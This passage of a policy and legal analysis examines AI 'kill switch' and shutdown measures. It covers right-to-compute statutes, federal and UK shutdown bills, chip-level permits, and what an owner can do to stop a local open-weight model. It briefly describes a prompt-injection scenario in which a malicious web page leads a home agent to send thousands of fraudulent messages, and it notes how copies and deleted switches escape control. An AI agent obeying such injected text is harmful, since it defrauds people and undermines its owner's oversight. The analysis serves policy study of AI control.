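Noise is a harder case. Montana's 2023 mining law expressly preserved existing noise ordinances, but Arizona's law does not mention them. If the teacher's fans kept the neighbours awake, the city would argue that a general noise limit regulates sound rather than computing. That argument should succeed, because the law probably wasn't meant to exempt computers from noise limits that apply to other machines. But the words "otherwise restrict" are broad, and the teacher could argue that the limit made it impossible to run the model overnight.

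It is also unclear whether the existing law covers fees. A large annual charge on home servers would arguably restrict their use, but a small registration fee might not. The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1045* (2026) proposed adding a ban on certain local taxes and fees to the same sections of the code, which suggests that its drafters doubted the existing wording was enough.

The law has no enforcement section, but a 2016 Arizona statute lets any legislator ask the attorney general to investigate a local rule that may conflict with state law. A city or county that keeps an unlawful rule can lose its share of state revenue. The teacher could therefore get help by writing to a legislator instead of hiring a lawyer, which may be more useful to a hobbyist than Montana's broader right.

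The law binds only cities, towns and counties, so state legislators, state agencies, landlords and homeowners' associations are free to restrict home computing. The law also does not stop police from searching the computer, though the US Constitution generally requires them to get a warrant first.

### Whether the federal bill could reach the teacher

No Arizona law could block a federal shutdown order, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow one against the teacher, who neither offers the model to others nor earns $500 million a year from it. The computing for gpt-oss-20b probably also cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold.

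The bill also exempts anyone who operates a model, or makes it available to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". People like the teacher are already far outside the definition, so the exemption adds almost nothing at present, but it would still protect them if the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must revise the definition every year, widened it. Barkley and Chinault object to computing thresholds even for only the largest developers, because such thresholds make it easier to regulate smaller developers later. The exemption addresses part of that objection, since only Congress could remove it.

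But the word "only" makes the exemption narrower than it looks. If the teacher let colleagues use the model over the internet for free, the exemption would still apply. If 200 of them paid $10 a month, the use would be commercial and the teacher would have to rely on the revenue threshold instead. The service would earn $24,000 a year, so the Secretary would have to lower the threshold more than 20,000-fold to cover it. A small company that hosts open-weight models and earns $40 million has more reason to worry.

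A translator who runs a model at home to finish paid work would also lose the exemption, because the use is commercial even though nobody else has access. The bill would still not cover the translator, because it applies only to people who offer a model to others. But the Secretary may rewrite that condition as well. The sponsors could therefore give home users more certainty by exempting anyone who runs a model solely for their own use, paid or not.

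When revising the definitions, the Secretary must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill does not specify how this should change the definitions. A Secretary might cover more companies that publish weights, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or fewer, because it is pointless to require a company to stop copies on other people's machines when it cannot do so.

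If the Secretary extended coverage to more of these companies, the wording of the shutdown duty could make it a violation to publish a covered model's weights, because a downloaded copy might still count as the company's own technology, which it must be able to stop. The better reading is that the duty covers only copies the company operates, because operating a model is part of what makes a company a covered entity. California's SB 1047 avoided this ambiguity by limiting its duty to copies the developer controlled, and the federal sponsors could do the same.

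### Stopping the developer and the download sites

Moonshot can shut down its own hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro at any time. For a short period, doing so would have cut off almost every user. The company launched the model as a hosted service on 23 October and promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, users could query the model but not download it. If a serious fault had appeared on the fifth day, Moonshot could have shut the service down and withheld the weights.

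Once the company has published the weights, it can only make new copies harder to get. It could ask Hugging Face, the site where it published them, to take them down, but anyone who already has the file can upload it elsewhere. Other sites also host such models. The description of the earlier Kimi K3, for example, also appears on GitCode, a Chinese platform that an American order would not reach.

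Moonshot could also withdraw its permission to use the model, if the licence allows that, but this would not affect the computers running it. A large company would probably stop using the model because it could not risk a lawsuit. The teacher might never hear about the change, and someone using the model for fraud would ignore it.

A downloaded copy becomes outdated if its developer stops releasing new versions. Raschka measured Kimi's gap at 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days on 3 December, 29 days later. A copy that was dangerous because it could defeat last year's security software may become less dangerous as defences improve. But this happens slowly, and it doesn't help people who haven't updated their computers.

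### Cutting the power at a data centre

If the teacher rented a server to run Kimi, the data centre could close the account or disconnect the machine. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it deployed. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the clause.

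To use this emergency power, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important networks had suffered a security or operational failure, that an AI system deployed by a data centre had helped to cause it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life would have qualified as catastrophic.

Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey ministers' instructions and keep a secure line open to receive them. Unlike companies under the American bill, they would also have had to hold regular emergency exercises. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to reverse the decision or order compensation. The minister would have had to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

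The clause was nevertheless a poor fit for private copies of open-weight models. It covered AI systems made available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It might not apply to a criminal who rented one server and ran Kimi to attack a hospital, because the criminal would not be offering the model to anyone, and the hospital would be a victim rather than a user. The drafters seem to have had popular hosted services in mind.

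Even where a minister could act, the renter could move the model to a data centre in another country. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying Kimi's 1,400 gigabytes takes a little over three hours, and copying gpt-oss-20b takes about two minutes.

MPs debated new clauses to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 16 June (Hansard, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch on powerful AI systems as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused about a week later. The Cabinet Office told reporters that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere,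 according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sympathised with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. In *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, he argues that one country's switch would be mostly ineffective unless AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperated.

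This is a good argument against relying on a national switch but a weaker one against having it. If an AI system were attacking British hospitals from a data centre near London, turning it off there would help, even if the attacker could start again abroad. Three hours might be long enough for the hospitals to disconnect their most important machines. The power would be no use against a model running in Virginia, where British ministers have no authority over data centres.

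The government's own amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would instead let ministers direct certain organisations, including those that provide essential services, to stop using or disable a supplier's products if the products created a risk to national security. Such a direction could apply to a local copy. For example, a minister could order a water company to disable an open-weight model on its own server, even if the developer was based abroad. But the power would not reach a teacher running a model on a gaming PC, because it covers only important organisations that ministers can identify.

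### Controls built into chips

Every copy of a model needs a chip to run on, so a control inside the chip could work even after the weights had spread. In one possible design, the chip would need a new digital permit every month and would slow down or stop without one. The government could disable a machine by refusing to renew its permit, without knowing where the machine was.

American proposals have concentrated on chips smuggled to China. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, proposed that advanced chips report their location and be unable to start without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced that month, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The act would not require an off switch, and it would not apply to a graphics card that the teacher bought in a Tucson shop.

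Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products have no kill switches and should not have any. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that hackers would eventually find a hidden control and that a flaw in hardware is very hard to repair. He compared kill switches to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, part of an American plan for encrypted telephones that government agents could unlock. A researcher found a serious weakness in it, and the plan failed.

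Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier to ask about possible backdoors in its chips. But its security argument is still good, especially against an off switch. A hacker who broke into a tracking system would learn where some chips were, while one who got control of an off switch could stop all the chips in a hospital or a bank at once. Nvidia later developed optional software for checking a chip's location, so it evidently does not consider every form of tracking unsafe.

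A chip-level switch would also be imprecise. The chip performs arithmetic and cannot reliably identify which model the arithmetic belongs to, since a user can alter the weights slightly or store them in another format. Stopping Kimi on a rented server would therefore mean stopping everything else on the same chips, perhaps including unrelated work such as weather forecasting.

A permit system would also not cover all the chips that matter. Chips already in use have no permit control, and replacing them would take years. According to TechNode, Huawei has announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Huawei does not answer to the US government. Small models don't need special chips. A permit system would therefore work best for very large models running on new American hardware. Most of that hardware is in data centres, where the operator can already turn it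 off, so the system would help most with foreign data centres whose operators refused to cooperate.

### The owner's own switch

The teacher can stop the model by closing the program or unplugging the computer. This stops that copy completely, and no government or company has to build anything for it to work. But the teacher must notice a problem and want to stop the model.

Suppose the teacher sets the model up as an agent with access to email and a web browser, then goes to school. A malicious web page tricks the agent into sending fraudulent messages. If it sends one every ten seconds, it will have sent 2,880 by the time the teacher comes home eight hours later. The internet provider might notice earlier and cut the connection, which would protect other people even though the model kept running. A simple time limit in the software would have done more good than the teacher's return or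 the provider's cutoff, and left the teacher in control of the model.

Legislators could require companies that sell software for running local agents to include such limits and a clear stop button. Many users would keep them, but someone determined to do harm could use free software and delete them. The police would then have to find the computer and get a warrant to seize it. They can do that for one house, but not quickly for 10,000 houses in several countries.

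### Whether private machines should have a remote switch

People who want more oversight of AI have good reason to worry about this. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model for hacking performs about as well as the best closed model did six or seven months earlier. If that continues, downloadable models will have by next summer the abilities that a company can withdraw today. Some of those models will be too large for a home computer, but a criminal group can rent or buy a server to run them.

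One response would be to stop companies from publishing model weights. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have acted before release, the only time a developer can still prevent every copy. But it would also have taken away models that millions of people use harmlessly, and it would not have applied to the Chinese company Moonshot.

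Another would be to require a remote switch in every private computer able to run a capable model. Barkley and Chinault expect more powerful chips to bring more calls to restrict which computers people may own, and they want a right to compute partly to guard against this. Their fear has a practical basis. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike security software, which organisations had chosen to install, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Foreign governments would be tempted to attack a compulsory switch in private machines, and officials at home could use it against a journalist or a political opponent.

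Local models can also protect people from the shutdown of a service they don't control. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 to comply with an American order, customers in other countries also lost them. In Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, industry critics of the Lords' proposal argued that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. A clinic with an open-weight model on its own server can keep working when a foreign service disappears.

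A remote switch in private machines therefore seems like a bad trade-off. The people it is meant to stop could use older chips or disable it, while everyone else would risk its failure or abuse. Oversight would achieve more before a model is published. Moonshot's 12 days of hosted access could be extended to a required period of perhaps 60 days, during which outsiders would test the model and the developer could still withdraw it. An American law could impose this requirement on Amazon but not on Moonshot, though it could forbid American data centres to host untested foreign models. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, that ban would affect most of the Americans who want to run it.

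## Whether right-to-compute laws would block a shutdown requirement

Montana's Right to Compute Act would probably stop a city from requiring a remote off switch in private computers. It is much less likely to stop a state agency from requiring a manual override at a waterworks or a working off switch at a large AI company, and it cannot stop a later Montana legislature from requiring all three. No court has applied the Act to a shutdown requirement, so these examples are hypothetical. Each assumes that a city or state agency makes the rule under its existing general powers and that someone sues.

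### A human override at a water plant

Montana's Department of Environmental Quality, which regulates public water systems, makes a rule for any supplier that lets an AI system control pumps or chemical dosing. The supplier must be able to switch to manual control within 30 minutes, and its staff must practise this twice a year. A private company that supplies a small town objects to paying an operator to be on call.

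The company has a claim partly because it is private. The Act protects the ability to "privately own or make use of" computational resources, and a town that owned its waterworks would have trouble arguing that its use was private. Local governments own many American water systems, so in many cases nobody could sue, except perhaps the firm that supplied the AI.

The court first asks whether the rule restricts the use of a computer. The department would point out that the AI can keep running the pumps every day of the year. But the Montana Legislature's enrolled bill defines government actions to include a "condition" and a "test", and this rule imposes both. A supplier that could not afford the operator would have to give up the AI. A court would therefore probably treat the rule as a restriction and ask the department to justify it.

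The Act's list of compelling interests does not include safe drinking water, but the list is open-ended. A judge would almost certainly accept that keeping a town's water clean is an interest "of the highest order".

The company would then propose a written policy as a less restrictive means. This argument is weak because an alternative counts only if it would achieve the law's purpose, and a written policy cannot restart a pump. A better argument is that a float switch, which turns on a pump when the water in a tank drops, could keep the town supplied without a person or an AI. If so, requiring people to operate the pumps goes further than safety requires.

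The department could avoid this argument by requiring a result, such as restoring safe pressure within 30 minutes without the AI, and letting the supplier use any reliable method. It could also exempt AI that only schedules maintenance. With those changes the rule should survive, and it would have a good chance even without them.

### An off switch for hosted models

The second rule applies to companies that sell Montanans access to a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. Each company must be able to stop its model within an hour of deciding to. It must demonstrate this once a year to a state agency, but the agency cannot order a shutdown.

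A company could sue whether it owns its servers or rents them, because the Act protects owners and their invitees. But the rule restricts very little, since the model keeps running and customers use it as before. The company can complain only about the cost of the mechanism and the yearly test.

The agency's purpose is to stop AI agents that attack other people's computers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it could easily show that the danger is real. The company's best reply is that the rule is unnecessary because hosted services can already stop their models. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two of its models within hours in June 2026. But cutting off customers' access to a model is easier than stopping thousands of agents mid-task, and a yearly test would show whether the company can do both.

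The rule should survive because neither of two alternatives the company might offer works as well. Publishing a description of its off switch would inform customers, but an agent's victims may not be customers. Blocking access from Montana would not protect a hospital in Billings from an agent released by a customer in Texas. The company may have more success arguing that a Montana agency has no authority to regulate servers in Virginia, but that argument does not depend on the right to compute.

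The result is less certain if the agency can also order a company to stop its model. Such an order would interrupt thousands of people's lawful use at once, and the agency would have to show that suspending one account or disabling one feature would not be enough. A power to order "any necessary action" would be easy to challenge, but requiring officials to try the smaller steps first, unless there was no time, would make it much easier to defend.

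### A remote switch on home computers

In the third case, a city bars residents from running a model with more than 10 billion parameters at home unless a city official can stop it remotely. A resident who drafts letters with gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion parameters, asks a court to block the ordinance.

The ordinance is plainly a restriction, because running software is the ordinary use of a computer and drafting letters is otherwise lawful. It would also face strict scrutiny under the narrower reading of the Act, which applies that test only to restrictions that infringe property or expression, because it limits both what the resident does with a machine and how the resident writes.

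The city has a serious purpose, because police cannot quickly seize thousands of home computers that are attacking a hospital. But the ordinance serves this purpose badly, since an attacker would delete the switch or use a smaller model trained for hacking. The letter writer, meanwhile, would have to let an official control a private computer.

A narrower ordinance could cover only agents that act on the internet unattended, and require a time limit instead of a remote switch. The city could fairly answer that criminals would ignore this ordinance too, but the same objection applies to its own. Since the city also has the burden of proof, it would very probably lose.

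More capable models might strengthen the city's case for regulating AI more than its case for this ordinance. If a downloadable model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, the city would have an overwhelming interest in keeping it out of homes. But a remote switch would still be a strange remedy, because everyone could use the model until an official noticed something wrong. A ban on that particular model would fit the danger better.

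### The deleted shutdown clause as evidence

The water company and the AI company would both argue from the bill's history that legislators considered mandatory shutdown and chose a written policy instead. The enrolled bill still shows the old title, with the words "REQUIRING SHUTDOWN CAPABILITIES" crossed out.

Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that when Congress deletes a limitation from a bill before passing it, a court may presume that Congress did not intend the limitation.

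The state would reply that legislators declined to impose an override on every facility themselves but did not forbid a water regulator to require one. The Supreme Court has supported this kind of argument too, refusing in *Mead Corp. v. Tilley* (1989) to rely on unexplained changes to a bill, which it called "mute intermediate legislative maneuvers." Under Montana's code, judges may not "insert what has been omitted" from a statute. That rule prevents a court from reading the deleted override back into the Act, but it should also prevent the court from adding a ban on overrides, which legislators never wrote.

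The state has the better argument, mainly because the legislature left the list of interests open and gave no reason for the deletion. The history could still influence a close case, because a judge unsure whether a written policy would protect the public well enough might notice that the legislature apparently thought it would.

### Cities, agencies and later legislatures

All three tests rest on the assumption that a city or an agency issued the rule under its general powers. An agency is in a stronger position if the legislature has specifically instructed it to act. If a 2027 statute directed the environmental department to require overrides, the water company's main objection would be to the statute.

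A new Montana law requiring remote shutdown switches in home computers would override the state's Right to Compute Act, even though the Act's text covers statutes as well. The Act defines a government entity to include the state and a government action to include "any law". But one legislature cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute, and Montana's code provides that a particular provision prevails over a general one when they are inconsistent. The override would be clearest if the new law began with the words "notwithstanding the Right to Compute Act".

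The Act would still have some influence. Courts try to make statutes fit together, so a judge might read a vague shutdown law narrowly to leave room for the right to compute. Legislators who wanted to restrict home computing would have to say so openly, which could lose them votes.

Ohio's bill is written to bind state agencies, but it may unintentionally bind the legislature slightly too. According to the text from the Ohio General Assembly, it forbids agencies to "enforce" any law that restricts computing without narrow tailoring. A company could argue that this stops an agency from enforcing an off-switch law that the General Assembly had passed. The argument should fail against a later law that names the agency responsible for enforcing it, but it might have some force against older statutes.

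Only a constitutional right would reliably bind a legislature. New Hampshire's failed amendment, CACR 6, would have done so, though a court would have had to decide how strict its test was. In Montana, legislators can send an amendment to the voters if 100 of all 150 members (two-thirds) agree. The Right to Compute Act received 111 votes across the two chambers, more than an amendment would need, although some of its supporters might have opposed making the right permanent.

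| Who makes the shutdown rule | Under Montana's Act | Under Ohio's bill | Under a constitutional right like CACR 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or county | Must pass strict scrutiny | Must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, unless home rule protects the city | Must respect the right |
| State agency | Must pass strict scrutiny, unless a later statute requires the rule | Must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, unless a later statute requires the rule | Must respect the right |
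| State legislature | Can override the right with a new statute | Exempt | Must respect the right |
| Congress | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### The supporters' distinction and its critics

Barkley and Chinault, leading supporters of the right to compute, would agree with much of this. They accept a human override for critical infrastructure, so they should not object to the water rule. They would reject the home ordinance because they believe government should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. The ordinance closely resembles their example of a family that needs special approval for a powerful server.

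The hosted off switch is a harder case for them. Like the override they accept, it requires a way to stop an AI system that is causing harm. But it also uses a computing threshold to decide who must comply, as did California's SB 1047, which they say would have set a "permission slip precedent".

The phrase "permission slip" exaggerates what SB 1047 required, because no official had to approve a developer's safety protocol or means of shutdown. The worry about precedent is more reasonable, because a legislature that has chosen one threshold can easily choose a lower one. But without a threshold, a shutdown requirement would have to cover everyone or be based on some other measure of danger.

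Barkley and Chinault also expect too much from a statute. They say a right to compute would give people in Colorado a defence against the state's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislature has since replaced that law with a milder one based mostly on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Colorado had adopted a right like Montana's in 2025, the new law would still have prevailed wherever the two conflicted. The licensing of large training runs, which they fear most, would probably also come from a legislature, so a right-to-compute statute would not stop it either.

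The more basic disagreement is about whether government should act before harmful conduct occurs. The sponsors of California's December 2026 bills think it should. Newsweek reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wants independent evaluation "at every step" and a power to shut models down "if the risks are too high".

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains why rules about conduct might not be enough. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks "perfectly legal frontier AI development activities" could create serious risks to public safety. A company might legally train a model that could disable a power grid, and punishing whoever later used it for that would come too late for the people who lost power. Bullock also argues that government needs more than days or months to build the expertise to handle such a model, and cites the hurried action against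 Anthropic in June as an example of what happens without that expertise.

A right to compute would make precautionary laws harder to defend when the evidence is uncertain, though it would not forbid them. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a free-speech case, illustrates this. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, relying on studies that linked the games to aggression. The US Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, which put the burden of proof, and therefore the risk of uncertainty, on the state. It decided that the studies did not prove that the games caused harm, and it struck the law down.

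A state that restricted an AI model before it had hurt anyone would face the same problem. Test results showing that the model could break into a well-defended network without help would be strong evidence. The amount of computing used in training would be much weaker evidence, because it only roughly predicts what a model can do. A precautionary rule would therefore be more likely to survive strict scrutiny if it used training compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones to restrict.

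Tests can still miss an ability that somebody discovers after release, and a court might demand better proof than anyone can produce in time. When the evidence is unclear, it seems right that the government should lose a case over a local ban on quiet home servers, but wrong that it should lose one over shutting down a model that might cause a pandemic. A right-to-compute law would do better to treat the two differently.

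### Computer code as speech

Unlike Montana's Act, the First Amendment binds state legislatures and Congress. Supporters of a right to compute can therefore cite court decisions from the 1990s and 2000s that treated computer code as speech. These decisions help people who publish code more than people who run it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The federal government classified encryption software as a weapon and told him to get an export licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that source code (the version of a program that people write and read) is expression, and that requiring permission to publish it was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose region includes Montana, Arizona and California. But the full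 court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding in Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

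The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied that distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading Snuffle's code. A company ordered not to publish its weights could still argue that researchers study and share them and that people use them to create text. That argument might persuade a court to apply the *Junger* test, but a government worried about cyberattacks would have a reasonable counterargument.

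Someone who only runs a downloaded model publishes no code, so they might do better to rely on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The case shows that a burden on the tools of expression can violate the First Amendment. A resident who writes with a local model could argue that the remote-switch ordinance singles out a writing tool. The city would reply that it is trying to prevent attacks, not restrict writing, and a court might well apply the milder test. Even then, the ordinance would be vulnerable because it burdens a great deal of harmless writing.

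These cases barely help the operator of the water plant, because turning on a pump expresses no idea. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are speech, but a duty to keep an off switch applies regardless of their content. The First Amendment would matter more if an official used the switch because of that content, for example to suppress a chatbot's criticism of the governor.

### Federal law and the Great American AI Act

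A state right-to-compute law gives no protection against a federal shutdown requirement, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the rule of preemption. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, companies in Montana would have to obey it despite the state's right-to-compute law.

Preemption could also help AI companies by blocking state shutdown requirements. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides some of them. An executive order alone cannot eliminate state laws, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties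 group, says the president has no authority to do so, Broadband Breakfast reports. But Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it, so even a doubtful legal threat may influence a state.

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that, for three years after enactment, the draft would override any state or local law specifically targeting the development of AI models. The draft would preserve general laws and laws about using or deploying AI.

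The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The three imaginary rules would be mostly unaffected. The water plant and home computer rules both concern the use of a model, and the hosted off switch rule would probably survive too if it applied only to models already in service. But a state could not copy the part of SB 1047 that required developers to be able to stop a training run. The draft would also leave Montana's Act in force, because the Act limits government and does not regulate developers.

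The boundary is less clear than this suggests. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists two other California laws that the draft would displace, in whole or in part. One requires summaries of training data, which clearly concerns development. The other requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. A watermark appears on what a model produces after release, but the company has to design it in beforehand. An off switch is also used after release and has to be designed in beforehand, so a company could argue that requiring one regulates development too.

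Bullock expects this sort of dispute because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and no court has interpreted it. Some commentators think the draft would displace only state laws on catastrophic risk and replace them with federal ones. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, and the watermarking example supports that doubt. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes passing it until its sponsors narrow the override.

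Another weakness of the draft, for anyone who wants an off switch, is that it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, while its official summary lists no federal power to stop a dangerous model.

Newsweek reported in December 2026 that nobody had formally introduced the draft as a bill, and warned that it could conflict with California's new proposals. Much of Senator Josh Becker's bill would be at risk, because its limits on computing apply to the development of stronger models. Bauer-Kahan's bill might survive in part, because an order to suspend a released model concerns deployment, unlike an order to stop training.

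In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In a change from the draft, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, so a state could still require an off switch. The three areas are disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

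The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people. The Secretary would not have to wait for an incident, as under the AI Kill Switch Act. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

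These limits address several objections to the Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no expiry date. An order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict only a developer, so officials could not issue one to someone who just runs a downloaded model. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done against Anthropic.

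Neither approach is likely to pass before the current Congress ends. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

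Democrats will control both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trahan took a step in that direction on 19 November when she called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that protect the public more than the federal ones do. California could then require a stricter off switch than Congress did. Montana could keep its right to compute but not use it to excuse a company from the federal minimum.
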